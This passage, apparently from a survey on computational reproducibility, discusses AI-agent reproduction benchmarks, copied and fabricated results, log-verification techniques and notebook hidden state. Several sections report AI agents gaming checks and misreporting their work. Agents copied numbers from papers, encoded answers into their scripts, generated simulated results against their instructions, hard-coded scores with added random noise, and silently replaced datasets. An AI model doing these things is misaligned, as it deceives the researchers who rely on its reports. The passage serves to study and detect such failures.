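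Two other kinds of failure concern where the reported number came from. In 46 attempts the agent ran a different experiment from the one the claim is about, in one case because it was the "cleanest to implement". In 38 it measured the wrong checkpoint, dataset or split. The log of such an attempt can accurately record a run whose result has no bearing on the claim. The agents weren't always at fault, since for seven papers the authors' own model description or configuration file contradicts the paper. Stronger agents were no better at measuring the right checkpoint, dataset or split. The two stronger agents got this wrong 21 times and the two weaker ones 17 times, whereas unchecked rewrites fell from 43 with the weaker agents to 20 with the stronger ones.

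Most of the remaining failures happened earlier in the attempt. The run ended before it produced a number (31 attempts), installation problems took up most of the effort (24), or the agent never launched the experiment (13). In nine attempts, the agent reported a number from the authors' files instead of one from its own run. Computing time was rarely the obstacle, as failed attempts used on average 29% of the time available.

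Having a single command to run seems to help reproduction. Of the 73 successful attempts, 58 ran the paper's main script, compared with 160 of the 299 labeled failed attempts. Part of this gap must come from the Reimplement papers, which have no script to run and are harder to reproduce anyway.

#### What a confirmed reproduction is worth

One of the 73 shows that the standard for a match can be too easy to meet. The paper proposes LayerNorm Scaling, a change to how language models train, and reports that it lowers perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 26.73 to 25.76. In the released code, a renamed setting had disabled the method. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found and fixed this, then measured a drop from 25.07 without the method to 24.93 with it. The auditor accepted this as a reproduction and noted the narrower gap as a minor deviation.

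Yet the improvement had shrunk from 0.97 to 0.14. The target was a single value, 25.76, and the range within 5% of it, about 24.5 to 27.0, includes both the agent's result without the method and the paper's own baseline. If 5% was the tolerance, an agent could have left out the method and still matched the target. For a claim that one method beats another, the target should have been the difference between their results.

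Salunkhe and colleagues did not test Claude, GPT or Gemini models as agents because of the cost, so the table provides little evidence of what the strongest agents can do in late 2026. They mention that recent models have nearly solved CORE-Bench, an older test in which agents rerun released code that is known to work. The rates might also overstate the ability of the four agents tested, since all four came out after the papers and may have been trained on the released code.

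### The ICML 2026 logbooks

RECLAIM had one auditor and a fixed list of targets. The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge was a much larger and looser experiment. The AI company Hugging Face and the research site AlphaXiv invited anyone with a coding agent to reproduce papers from that year's ICML. The challenge ran from July 15 to August 2, 2026, and offered $4,000 in computing credits as prizes (Hugging Face, *ICML 2026 Agent Repro*, 2026).

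Participants had to publish a "logbook" with one page for each major claim. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the guide for the agents, tells them to start every experiment through a recording program:

```bash
trackio logbook run --page "Claim 1" -- python repro.py
```

The recorder runs the command that follows the double dash. It saves the exact command, scripts, output, exit code and duration, and lists the result files the command created or changed. It cuts off long output, so participants also had to upload the whole working folder. They had to record the GPU type and the scale of the experiment relative to the paper's, and label reduced versions as "toy".

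Agents write plain-text notes between the captured runs. In the guide's sample note, the agent reports a score of 0.841 against 0.843 in the paper and adds "within noise". These notes are an agent's own claims, so a reader has to compare them with the captured output next to them.

A captured run may also be irrelevant to the claim being checked. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, examined a paper on how language models learn to deceive when training rewards them for passing tests. In the recorded experiment, a small commercial model solved two of five mathematics problems. The first claim listed in the logbook is that the paper constructs a particular programming task that induces deception, and no score on five mathematics problems could support or weaken that claim. The evidence is labelled toy-scale in the logbook. Even when the record is complete, someone has to check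 whether the command is relevant to the claim.

Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers, from which the organizers had extracted 35,908 claims. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, a low bar given that the average paper had about 16 claims. Only 266 papers (12%) were reproduced in full. In 23% of papers, the judge found at least one claim that a participant had falsified or contested. Many of the other attempts were inconclusive because files were missing or the experiment was too small.

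Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, or 11% of the total. A conflict requires at least two logbooks on the same paper, so if some papers had only one, the rate among the rest must be higher. The verdicts "reproduced" and "not reproduced" don't explain why two teams disagreed. With both logbooks, a reader can compare the commands and may find that one team trained for a tenth as long or used a different model.

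The challenge did uncover real errors. Abid lists four kinds that the review confirmed:

- A theorem about robustness had a flaw.
- Some counterexamples to a claim appeared only late, so short experiments had missed them.
- The loss function in one paper's code (the quantity that training minimizes) differed from the one in its theory.
- Padding tokens, the filler that brings texts to equal length, had distorted an evaluation.

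Authors have confirmed several of the findings and begun corrections. A log records how long an experiment ran and what went into it, so it would help with the second finding and perhaps the fourth. Someone had to read the proof or compare the code with the equations to find the other two.

Other errors alleged in the papers turned out to be the participants' own. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, the organizers instructed the judge not to trust an agent's assessment of itself and re-verified every claimed falsification. Some of the falsifications did not hold up. Hugging Face's staff also read the winners' logbooks, but most of the positive verdicts seem to rest on the automated judge alone, so wrongly confirmed claims are more likely to remain in the totals than wrongly falsified ones. Checking every positive verdict by hand would have been hard. A commenter replying to the runner-up,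 ProCreations, rebuilt the leaderboard from the public records and credits the top participant with 363 logbooks, about 19 a day.

### When the agent sets its own standard

In both RECLAIM and the challenge, someone other than the agent decides whether the evidence is good enough. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, build part of that decision into the agent's working folder. Their workflow, Paper-replication, is for independent replication: the agent sees the paper but not the authors' code. It lists the claims it has to reproduce, called targets, and for each one it must assemble a bundle of evidence,

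E = (ŷ, R, P, C, G)

where ŷ is the result, R the record of the run that produced it, P its provenance (code, configuration, seed, and the passages in the paper that justify the implementation), C the comparison with the paper's value, and G the place where the result appears in the final report. The agent can't mark a target as matched while any of the five is missing. Separate programs check the records, and they also compare hashes to catch figures that the agent has simply copied from the paper. The agent is finished only when every target has accepted evidence, so it can't end the job by announcing that it is done.

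Hans and Bilionis ran the workflow twelve times on four papers about methods such as neural networks that solve physics equations. All twelve runs passed the final check, with all 158 targets matched. But repeated runs on the same paper differed in how close their numbers came to the published ones, how the paper was divided into targets, and what rules determined a match.

An agent that fails the check keeps working until it passes, so a perfect pass rate is less surprising than it looks. The check ensures that every result can be traced to a run, which is more than most published papers offer. But a result that passes may still be far from the paper's, because the agent writes the acceptance rule for each target. Hans and Bilionis let the agent write these rules because some claims concern the shape of a curve or the form of an equation, and no single percentage would suit every claim.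 An agent could still choose a loose rule or leave a difficult claim off the list of targets. Anyone who receives one of these folders should therefore read the targets and their rules before looking at how many the agent matched.

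## Copied results and fabricated logs

Someone writing a reproduction script usually already has the reported numbers, which are in the paper and often also in a results file or notebook that the authors released. A copied result is an output taken from one of these sources instead of computed. Salunkhe and colleagues gave an attempt a score of zero for a copied result.

Suppose a script that trains and tests the image classifier outputs 79.4% with probability 0.8, and a script that prints a stored figure does so with probability 0.99 (both probabilities are invented). An output of 79.4% then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.99, or about 0.81, for the claim that the script computes its result. This makes the claim slightly less likely, because the script that prints a stored figure outputs that number more often. To judge the claim, a reader needs to know how the script got the number.

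The author's own log can't prove that a run took place, since anyone can write a text file. The run described in the classifier's log never happened, yet the log has matching hashes, a believable training time of 5 hours and 12 minutes, and correct arithmetic.

### Artisan: regenerating a table with hidden digits

*Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (Baek and Pradel, 2026) presents Artisan, an AI agent that writes reproduction scripts. The agent receives a paper, its artifact and one of the paper's numerical tables, and must write a script that regenerates the table. The script must run without the agent, so a person can read it and rerun it.

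The agent gets the table with a question mark in place of each digit. An entry of 15 becomes "??", which shows how many digits the number has but not its value. Baek and Pradel introduced this masking after an agent with access to the full table put an encoded copy in its script. Agents also struggled to arrange their output like the paper's table, so a separate language model, called the format tool, uses the output to fill in the masked table.

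Two judges check each script the agent submits. The output judge runs the script in a fresh container and compares the result with the real table. If the script crashes, the agent gets the error message. If some numbers are wrong, the agent learns which entries it got right, but the real values of the others stay hidden. In one example, a script correctly counted 7,799,929 resolved function calls but found 168,482 unresolved ones where the paper has 260,249. The agent saw the first number confirmed and "???,???" for the second. This feedback leaks a little information because each rejection rules out a value, and a one-digit entry has only ten possible values.

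If the numbers match, the method judge, a language model, reads the script and puts it in one of three classes:

- **Copied results:** the script takes the values from the paper or from a stored results file.
- **Last-mile reproduction:** the script processes stored raw data but skips some time-consuming steps.
- **Full reproduction:** the script performs the most complete reproduction possible, from generating the raw data to analyzing it.

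Artisan accepts last-mile and full reproductions. It rejects copied results and tells the agent to find another way.

A script that reads the classifier's accuracy of 0.794 from a stored `metrics.json` copies the result. A script that loads the model's stored predictions for the 5,000 test images and counts 3,970 correct ones is a last-mile reproduction, and one that trains the model first is a full reproduction.

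Baek and Pradel accept last-mile scripts because some full experiments take hundreds of hours, and checking the analysis is still worthwhile. Anyone who runs such a script still has to trust the stored predictions, so the difference between copying and last-mile reproduction is partly one of degree. But a skeptical reader can examine much more in a file of 5,000 predictions than in a single number. She can check, for instance, which images the model got wrong and whether those mistakes are plausible.

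### 44 of 60 tables

Baek and Pradel tested Artisan on 60 tables from 23 software-engineering papers published in 2024. They chose artifacts that had a reusability badge, were containerized, gave the same output every time and needed no GPU. They had already reproduced at least part of each table by hand, so all 60 tasks were feasible.

Using OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Artisan reproduced 44 of the 60 tables, at an average cost of $0.45 and 48 minutes per table. Baek and Pradel also ran it with individual parts removed, and compared it with mini-swe-agent, the general coding agent it builds on:

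| Version (all with GPT-5.1) | Full | Last-mile | Copied | Wrong numbers | Script error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artisan | 24 | 20 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| without the method judge | 9 | 18 | 21 | 8 | 4 |
| without the output judge | 13 | 14 | 1 | 19 | 13 |
| without the format tool | 17 | 18 | 9 | 13 | 3 |
| mini-swe-agent | 9 | 5 | 12 | 22 | 12 |

Baek and Pradel classified the matching scripts by hand, so these counts don't rely on the method judge's own verdicts.

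Removing the method judge increased the number of copied scripts from 2 to 21, while the number of matching tables rose only from 46 to 48. Someone who counted only matches would have preferred the version without the judge, although 21 of its 48 matches were copies.

The agent could still copy results when the digits were hidden, because the same numbers were available elsewhere. Baek and Pradel examined 30 copied scripts. In 12, the agent copied result files in the artifact, in seven it extracted the table from the paper's PDF, and in another seven it used outputs saved in notebooks. In three it worked out the values from the surrounding text, and in one it downloaded a preprint of the paper.

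To measure the method judge's accuracy, they gave it those 30 copied scripts and 60 honest ones that they had prepared themselves:

| Actual method | Judged full | Judged last-mile | Judged copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 28 | 1 | 1 |
| Last-mile | 11 | 18 | 1 |
| Copied | 0 | 3 | 27 |

The judge accepted 58 of the 60 honest scripts and 3 of the 30 copied ones, so its approval has a likelihood ratio of about 9.7 (0.967 / 0.1). That is much stronger evidence than a match alone. But the ratio is uncertain because, with only 30 copied scripts, the true acceptance rate for copied scripts could plausibly be from 2% to 27%.

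The judge was much worse at distinguishing last-mile from full reproduction. Of the 39 scripts it labeled full, 11 were last-mile, so anyone who needs to know whether the compute-intensive steps ran should check the script themselves.

The judge made one of its mistakes on a script that ran an analysis and then copied the file the analysis had just written. The judge can't run code, so it mistook the new file for a stored one. An evaluator could have avoided this by checking when the file was last modified, as PaperBench does.

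Artisan would need changes before it could handle most machine-learning papers. It requires an exact match, but training often gives slightly different numbers each time. The test also excluded papers that need GPUs.

### Research agents that invent results

An agent that writes a new paper has no published result to copy. If its experiment fails, it can report the failure or make up a result.

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *MLR-Bench*, collected 201 open-ended research tasks from machine-learning workshops and had the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carry out experiments for ten of them. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from synthesized or placeholder data. The execution logs showed that this tended to happen when the code crashed or a software dependency was missing. The agent then generated simulated results, even when its instructions explicitly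 told it not to fabricate any.

Human reviewers caught some of these cases from the paper alone. One reviewer noticed that random guessing had scored 0.65 when it should have scored about 0.5. An automated judge that could also read the code and logs found more cases.

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with newer models. They had three agents write 39 computer-science papers each, 117 in total, and compared every paper with its code and output files. The paper didn't match the files in 5% of cases for Codex (GPT-5.4), 31% for Claude Code (Opus 4.6) and 77% for Kimi Code (K2.5). These figures also include papers that describe a setting or component the code doesn't have, so they aren't pure fabrication rates. One Claude Code paper, for example, claimed to cover 87 benchmark programs when the files supported only 20.

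In other cases, the results were plainly invented. For a paper on adapting image models, Kimi Code hard-coded benchmark scores into the program, then generated the result of each "run" by drawing random numbers around them. The published results matched the hard-coded scores almost exactly. A clean re-run of such a program would produce numbers close to the paper's, with believable variation between runs, so only someone who read the code would notice that no model was involved.

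Zhang and colleagues attribute Codex's low rate partly to the agent's habit of running small, cautious experiments, but they judged 41% of its papers too limited to support much of a conclusion.

Reviewers who see only the paper miss much of this. An automated reviewer without access to the files gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the 5.42 it gave typical human submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR. When the three agents reviewed the papers with access to the files, average scores were 0.42 to 0.86 points lower. Because the reviewers were different, access to the files may not explain all of the difference.

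In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) gave six research systems specifications based on eight prize-winning ICML papers and obtained 45 manuscripts. An automated conference review accepted ten, which human experts then reviewed. In 59% of their reviews, the experts reported fabricated or unsupported claims, but they did not check the experiments.

The rate was lowest, at 33%, for CycleResearcher, which writes text but cannot run experiments, so any experimental results in its papers must be invented. The numbers of papers are small, but experts evidently can't reliably tell from a well-written manuscript whether anyone ran the experiment.

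These rates are for the models and systems tested, and newer ones may differ. Some developers now design research systems to stop unsupported claims from spreading. *AutoResearch* (2026) reports 5 "issue events" for its system against 11 to 27 for others, but these counts come from a single retrieval task, which is too little to establish a general rate.

### How much logs and code help an auditor

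Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on an artificial task. They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a valid method was unlikely to score much above 80% or 70%, respectively. In 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy three times and 97.5% once. It had replaced the supplied data with smaller samples or with data it generated itself, and it did not always disclose this in its papers.

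An auditor rarely knows the ceiling in advance, so Luo and colleagues measured how well a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect four kinds of bad practice: choosing easy benchmarks, leaking data, misusing metrics, and reporting only the runs that did best on the test set. For each kind, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the problem. The model judged every project from the paper alone, and again with the logs and code.

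| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Problems detected | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did about as well as chance, and a warning had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06 (47.0 / 44.3). Logs and code raised the ratio to 2.6 (78.3 / 30.0). Accuracy rose most for data leakage, from 45.5% to 80.0%, because the code shows how the program splits its data.

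A ratio of 2.6 is still modest. If one project in ten had a problem, the auditor would flag about 35 of every 100 projects, and only 8 of those warnings would be right. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with AI-generated papers. Their results support that, but a person would have to check each warning before acting on it.

Invented numbers were not one of the four problems, so the experiment doesn't measure how well an auditor detects them. Luo and colleagues also created some of the cases themselves. For data leakage, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, and edited the logs to match. Those logs described the problem accurately, but someone who wanted to hide it would have a reason to leave it out.

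### Hashes, timestamps and logs held by others

Several techniques make a log harder to falsify. The easiest is to compute a hash of the log, which takes seconds. The hash can show that the log hasn't changed since then, but not that its contents are true, because an invented log can be hashed too. If the log's author stores the hash in the same folder as the log, she can also edit the log and replace the hash.

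An author can't change a file unnoticed once someone else holds its original hash. A timestamping service signs the hash together with the date, usually for little or no money and without seeing the file. The signature proves that the file existed by that date, so an author could use it to show that she finalized her test set before she trained the model. If she also timestamped the log after each epoch of a five-hour, 90-epoch run, the signatures would show that the log grew over those five hours and wasn't written in one go afterwards. They would not show that a real model produced the entries.

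Logs held by a third party are stronger evidence. The training program sends each measurement to an outside service as it runs, and the service records when each one arrived. If the author can't delete runs, a reader can also see any failed attempts before the successful one. But the service stores whatever it receives, including invented values. Authors also have to trust it with unpublished work.

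Tools for signing machine-learning models are becoming easier to use. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of one that can record signatures in a public, append-only log. A signature identifies who released a model and shows that it hasn't changed since, but doesn't show how well the model performs.

### Attestation by trusted hardware

Some processors can provide signed evidence of which program they are running. The chip hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key that only the chip holds. A reader checks the signature with the manufacturer's help. If the program also includes hashes of its input and output in the signed statement, the reader learns that this program produced this number from this dataset, without having to rerun it or trust the author's log.

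She still has to read the program. If `make_table.py` contains the line `accuracy = 0.794`, the chip will faithfully certify that it ran.

Attestation requires suitable hardware and some extra engineering. Nvidia has offered it on its data-center graphics processors since the H100. The slowdown depends on the task, and much of it comes from encrypting data sent to and from the graphics processor. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype that runs AI safety benchmarks this way, so that outsiders can verify a score without seeing the model's weights.

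The main objection is that the guarantee depends on the chip's security. In October 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that an attacker with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract its attestation keys, even if the machine was fully updated. The attacker could then forge attestations, including ones about work on Nvidia's graphics processors. This matters a great deal if the author owns the machine, since the author is the person the reader wants to check. Attestation from a cloud provider's machine is more convincing because the author can't open the server.

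### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a way to check training without special hardware. During training, the author saves the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the settings, hashes of the data and a record of which examples the program used at each step. A verifier then repeats selected parts of the run. She loads the weights W saved at step t, trains for the next k steps on the recorded examples, and compares her weights W′ with the author's. She accepts that part if

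‖W′(t+k) − W(t+k)‖ ≤ δ

where the left side is the distance between the two sets of weights and δ is the tolerance. It has to be above zero because different hardware gives slightly different results.

If the checks pass, the verifier has evidence that the author trained this model on this data. The method does not test whether the author measured the accuracy correctly.

Suppose the classifier has 25 million weights, which take up about 100 MB. Saving them after each of the 90 epochs takes 9 GB. Repeating nine epochs takes the verifier about 31 minutes, compared with 5 hours and 12 minutes for the whole run. If ten of the 90 epochs were false and she picked her nine at random, she would find at least one false epoch about 67% of the time. With only one false epoch, her chance would fall to 10%. Jia and colleagues therefore have the verifier check the largest changes in the weights, because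 a forger who skips most of the training needs large changes somewhere to reach the final weights.

Rui Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) later undermined the scheme's security in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* by producing false records that passed verification and took less computation than real training. In *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2023), a group that includes several of the scheme's original authors, reported further weaknesses and concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a better theoretical understanding of how training behaves. A passed check is still reasonable evidence against carelessness or a crude fake, but not against a determined forger.

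Researchers have since tried to remove the weak points. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) found a way to make training match exactly across several types of graphics processor, so a verifier would not need the tolerance. Others use zero-knowledge proofs, which certify cryptographically that a computation was done correctly and reveal nothing else about it. These don't depend on a tolerance or a trusted chip, but they are extremely slow to produce. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues needed about 15 minutes per training step for a network with 10 million weights. At that speed, certifying a run of 10,000 steps would take about 104 days.

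## Hidden state and differences in the computing environment

Scripts released in good faith can also fail on other people's machines or give different results there. The original run may have depended on hidden state, which is anything the script neither creates nor fetches, such as a leftover file or a variable in memory. The new machine may have different library versions or a different graphics processor, or a remote service may have changed since the original run.

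### A three-cell notebook

Many researchers write their analyses in Jupyter notebooks, documents that combine text, code and the code's output. The code sits in blocks called cells. An author can run the cells in any order and as often as she likes, and they all share the same variables in memory. Suppose the author of the image classifier saved this notebook:

```
In [1]:  rate = 0.1              # learning rate

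In [3]:  rate = rate / 10

In [4]:  print(rate, train_and_test(rate))
         0.001 0.794
```

The numbers in brackets give the order in which the researcher ran the cells. Someone else who runs the notebook from top to bottom trains the model at a learning rate of 0.01 and gets, say, 77.1%. Repeating the run will never show them the rate of 0.001.

The author had run the second cell twice, which divided the learning rate by ten twice. Jupyter keeps only the latest execution number for each cell, so the only traces of the first division were the missing number 2 and the printed rate of 0.001. If she then copied the learning rate from the code into her paper, the paper and the code would agree, but both would give the wrong rate for the run that scored 79.4%.

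*A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks* (Pimentel, Murta and colleagues, 2019) notes that editing or deleting a cell after running it can also produce such a notebook. Unlike a deletion, an edit doesn't leave a gap in the numbering.

A deleted cell often causes a crash, which is at least easy to notice. Nguyen, Gill and Gulzar (2025), in *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?*, describe a deep-learning tutorial that calls `softmax()`. According to its text, the function is provided, but no cell defines it. The saved output is fine, so the definition must still have been in memory when the author last ran the notebook. On a fresh start, Python stops with an undefined-name error.

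In *FlowBook*, Freund, Berger and colleagues (2026) measured how easily such mismatches arise. Their tool records which variables each cell reads and writes. It flags a cell that overwrites a value it has read, as the middle cell above does, or a value that an earlier cell has read. In 61 notebooks from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, it flagged 203 cells. For 126 of them (62%), re-running cells changed a visible output. These are places where an author could make a mistake, so the figure doesn't measure how many saved outputs were wrong. A small change usually fixes the problem. If the middle cell stored its result under a new name, as in `final_rate = rate / 10`, running it twice would do no harm.

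The tool in *Plainbook* (2026) removes the problem by always running cells in order, starting with an empty memory. A reproduction script can do the same for an ordinary notebook with one command:

```bash
jupyter nbconvert --to notebook --execute analysis.ipynb
```

The author should leave out the option `--allow-errors`, which makes the command carry on after a cell has crashed.

### Leftover files and manual steps

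A new process starts with empty memory, but it can still read old files on disk. Suppose `resize.py` saves resized images in a folder named `cache` and reuses them on later runs. If the author changes the image size from 224 to 256 pixels but forgets to delete the cache, her model will still train on 224-pixel images, and she will incorrectly report the size as 256 pixels.

If the cache isn't in the artifact, a clean re-run creates new images at 256 pixels, and the accuracy may change. If the researcher committed the cache with the code, the script loads it and prints an accuracy of 79.4%, but the claim about image size is still wrong. The `rm` line in the sample script wouldn't remove the cache, because it deletes only `.venv`, `data` and `results`.

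Many training programs resume from a saved checkpoint if they find one. If a checkpoint remains from an abandoned run, a new 90-epoch run starts with partly trained weights.

Other hidden dependencies also behave differently depending on what the author shipped:

| Hidden dependency | Missing from the artifact | Shipped with the artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Cached features | script recomputes them, and the result may change | script loads the old ones and matches the paper |
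| Leftover checkpoint | training starts from scratch | training resumes from the old weights |
| Data cleaned by hand | run stops, or uses the uncleaned data | run matches, but nobody can check the cleaning |
| Absolute path, such as `/home/anna/images` | run stops | run usually still stops, because the folder has a new location |
| Password or access key | remote service refuses the request | run works until the key expires, and strangers can misuse the key |
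| Environment variable | run stops or falls back on a default value | run matches if the script sets the variable |

An environment variable is a setting stored in the author's terminal session. The line `set -u` in the sample script catches a missing variable only if bash itself expands it. If `train.py` reads `IMAGE_SIZE` and defaults to 224 when it is unset, the run continues at the wrong size without an error.

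A clean re-run therefore usually reveals what the author forgot to include, but often misses stale files that she did include. A "burn" step like Claerbout's would reveal those too if it deleted every file that the script is supposed to generate.

Manual steps are harder to recover, since no file records them. *ReproBridge* gives an example from *Effective Model Pruning*, a paper on shrinking neural networks. The released code requires the validation images to be in one folder per class. When the images were in the wrong layout, the code put all 10,000 in the same class and kept running. The validation loss (a measure of error) was 8.898, against 2.303 in the paper. After a script sorted the images by their true labels, the loss was 2.288. The researchers had presumably sorted the folder themselves and forgotten about it.

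Small exclusions of data can do the same. The 20% Statistician's *Automatic computational reproducibility checks with Metacheck* (2026) demonstrates a checking tool on a psychology paper with deliberate mistakes. One mistake is that the shared data include a value the authors removed before their analysis without reporting it. Undisclosed exclusions also occur in real papers. In *Challenges in the computational reproducibility of linear regression analyses*, Jones, Barnett and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed three statistical models from each of 20 health papers with usable data, and could reproduce eight of the papers. Obstacles included inadequately described exclusions and adjustments, and variables in the data that were hard to match to those in the text.

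#### Starting from the final dataset or from raw data

Whether a result can be reproduced can depend heavily on where the re-run starts. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams that checked 64 articles published in the journal *Psychological Science* in 2024 and 2025. It found that 58.2% of articles were fully reproducible when teams started from the article's final dataset (a last-mile reproduction), but only 28.4% were when teams started from the raw data.

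Much of this gap comes from missing material. The final dataset was fully available for 74.6% of articles, while full raw data and complete data-cleaning scripts were each available for 46.3%. If every full success came from an article with fully available data, the success rates among those articles would be about 78% from the final dataset and 61% from raw data, a gap of 17 percentage points instead of 30.

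Among packages with a clear readme, 87.5% were fully reproducible from the final dataset, compared with 48.3% of those with an unclear readme and 50.0% of those with none. But only 16 packages had a clear readme, and authors who write clear instructions probably write tidier code too.

Some teams also found that a package seemed to have changed since publication. In that case nobody can tell whether an error was in the original files or was introduced later. Brodeur and colleagues recommend repositories that keep permanent, numbered versions.

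### Re-running notebooks by the thousand

The largest studies of hidden dependencies use notebooks, because researchers can download and run them automatically. Pimentel and colleagues collected about 1.16 million distinct notebooks from GitHub repositories created between 2013 and April 2018. They tried to run 863,878 Python notebooks whose cell numbers gave a clear execution order.

Before running each notebook, the researchers installed the packages its authors had declared. If none were declared, they installed Anaconda, a large bundle of scientific software. They allowed each notebook five minutes to run. Of the notebooks they tried, 24.11% ran without an error, and 4.03% reproduced the saved results.

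Pimentel and colleagues ran the cells in the recorded order, which wasn't top to bottom in about 36% of notebooks with a clear order. They also left out cells that the author hadn't run. The 4% is therefore not the pass rate for a clean run from top to bottom, and they suspect that their choice of order may have lowered it. The collection also included any notebooks people had posted on GitHub, whether or not they meant others to reuse them.

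Samuel and Mietchen (2023), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, looked only at notebooks belonging to published research. They searched PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles, and found 27,271 notebooks. They tried the 15,817 Python notebooks that came with a standard list of dependencies:

- For 10,388 notebooks, all the declared packages installed.
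- Of these, 1,203 ran without an error.
- Of those, 879 gave results identical to the saved ones.

Published notebooks that ran usually gave the right results (73% of the time, compared with 17% in the earlier study). Most of the notebooks that could not be reproduced failed before producing a result to compare.

In the 2024 journal version, Samuel and Mietchen compare this run with one from 2021. Among notebooks whose packages installed, 84.4% crashed in 2021 and 87.6% in 2023. The collection had almost tripled in between, so the small rise doesn't measure the change in crash rate for the same notebooks.

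Only 390 of the notebooks stopped because of an undefined name, the typical sign of a deleted cell. Hidden state could still affect more notebooks than that, because a notebook stops at its first error, and a missing package tends to stop it in the first few cells, before it reaches the undefined name.

Later studies tried to repair the notebooks that failed. Nguyen and colleagues ran 42,546 unmodified notebooks from GitHub repositories with at least four stars, and 34,659 failed. They judged only 21.3% of the failures to be beyond repair, since a missing package or data file doesn't necessarily mean the code is wrong. But their automatic repairs got only 5.4% of the failing notebooks to run to the end. Some of those repairs used a language model to generate substitutes for missing data, which can show that the code runs but can't reproduce a result.

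Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026), in *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, went back to 443 of the biomedical notebooks, built a container for each repository, and scanned the code for unlisted packages. This solved the installation problems in 64 of 96 repositories. Even so, only 59 notebooks ran without an error, and in 15 every cell matched.

| Study | Notebooks | Tried | Ran without error | Same results |
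|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pimentel and colleagues | any on GitHub | 863,878 | 24.1% | 4.0% |
| Samuel and Mietchen | biomedical articles | 15,817 | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | popular on GitHub | 42,546 | 18.5% | not measured |
| Samuel and colleagues | biomedical articles, in containers | 443 | 13.3% | 3.4% |

The percentages in the table are shares of all the notebooks tried, including those whose packages never installed. The last row doesn't mean that containers made things worse, since the 443 notebooks aren't a random sample of the earlier ones. (The 2026 paper also mentions a success rate of 71.5% for repositories without a dependency list, which is hard to square with 59 notebooks out of 443.)

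Once the installation problems were resolved, others appeared. Of the 384 notebooks that still failed, 172 lacked a module and 93 lacked a file, often because the code used an absolute path from the author's machine. Others needed login details for cloud storage, which no container can supply.

### The layers of an environment

A run depends on layers of software and hardware that the author may not have chosen deliberately. Any of these layers can make the run fail, and most can also change its result without producing an error message.

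Software packages are the top layer of the computing environment. In early 2024, torchvision, PyTorch's image library, began smoothing images stored as PyTorch tensors by default when shrinking them. After an upgrade, a classifier that relied on the old default would receive slightly different pixels, and its accuracy might change.

Some packages need a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions. Pimentel and colleagues found that 8.7% of the failed installations they examined were missing a compiler, library or other outside tool. Two compilers can also arrange the same arithmetic differently, which can change the last digits of a result.

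The GPU driver is the program through which the operating system uses the graphics processor. If the driver is too old for the installed version of PyTorch, PyTorch reports that there is no GPU. Many scripts then fall back on the CPU, and a run that should take six hours hits the time limit. The same thing can happen when someone starts a container without the option that gives it access to the GPU. Muttakin, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research*, lost five hours this way. The only error message was "division by zero", presumably because the program had divided by the number of GPUs.

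The type of GPU also affects reproducibility. An agent in *ReproBridge* couldn't run the code from a paper on image recognition because it never found a set of library versions that worked together on an H100. A GPU with less memory may force someone reproducing a paper to process fewer images at a time, which changes how the model trains. Even with enough memory, two types of GPU can give slightly different numbers.

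Datasets on remote servers can disappear or change. When Samuel and Mietchen first ran their study in 2021, 49 of the repositories named in articles were gone, and all 49 were still gone two years later. The hash check in the sample script would detect a changed file but can't restore the original.

#### Models behind a remote interface

Remote models are harder to deal with than remote datasets, because nobody outside the provider can keep a copy. Suppose the classifier's author had used a commercial language model to label her training images. Her script sends each image to the provider and names the model to use. If that name refers to the newest version, the provider can replace the model at any time, and the script will run as before but get different labels.

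A dated version name is safer, but it works only until the provider retires that version. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it was withdrawing its Codex models, which many published experiments had used. After researchers complained, it kept access open for them. A provider may also change the instructions or filters around a model without changing the model's name.

An author who uses a commercial model can save every request and response, with the date and the model's full version name. The script can then recompute the results from the saved responses, but a reader has to trust that the model produced them. An open-weight model is better for a claim that doesn't depend on a particular commercial model, because anyone can store the weights and check their hash.

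ReproBridge drew 50 papers at random from ICML 2026 spotlights with released code and had to drop four because those papers required access to closed models.

### Version lists, lock files, containers and Nix

Authors have several ways to record an environment:

| Method | What it fixes | What it leaves open | How it decays |
|---|---|---|---|
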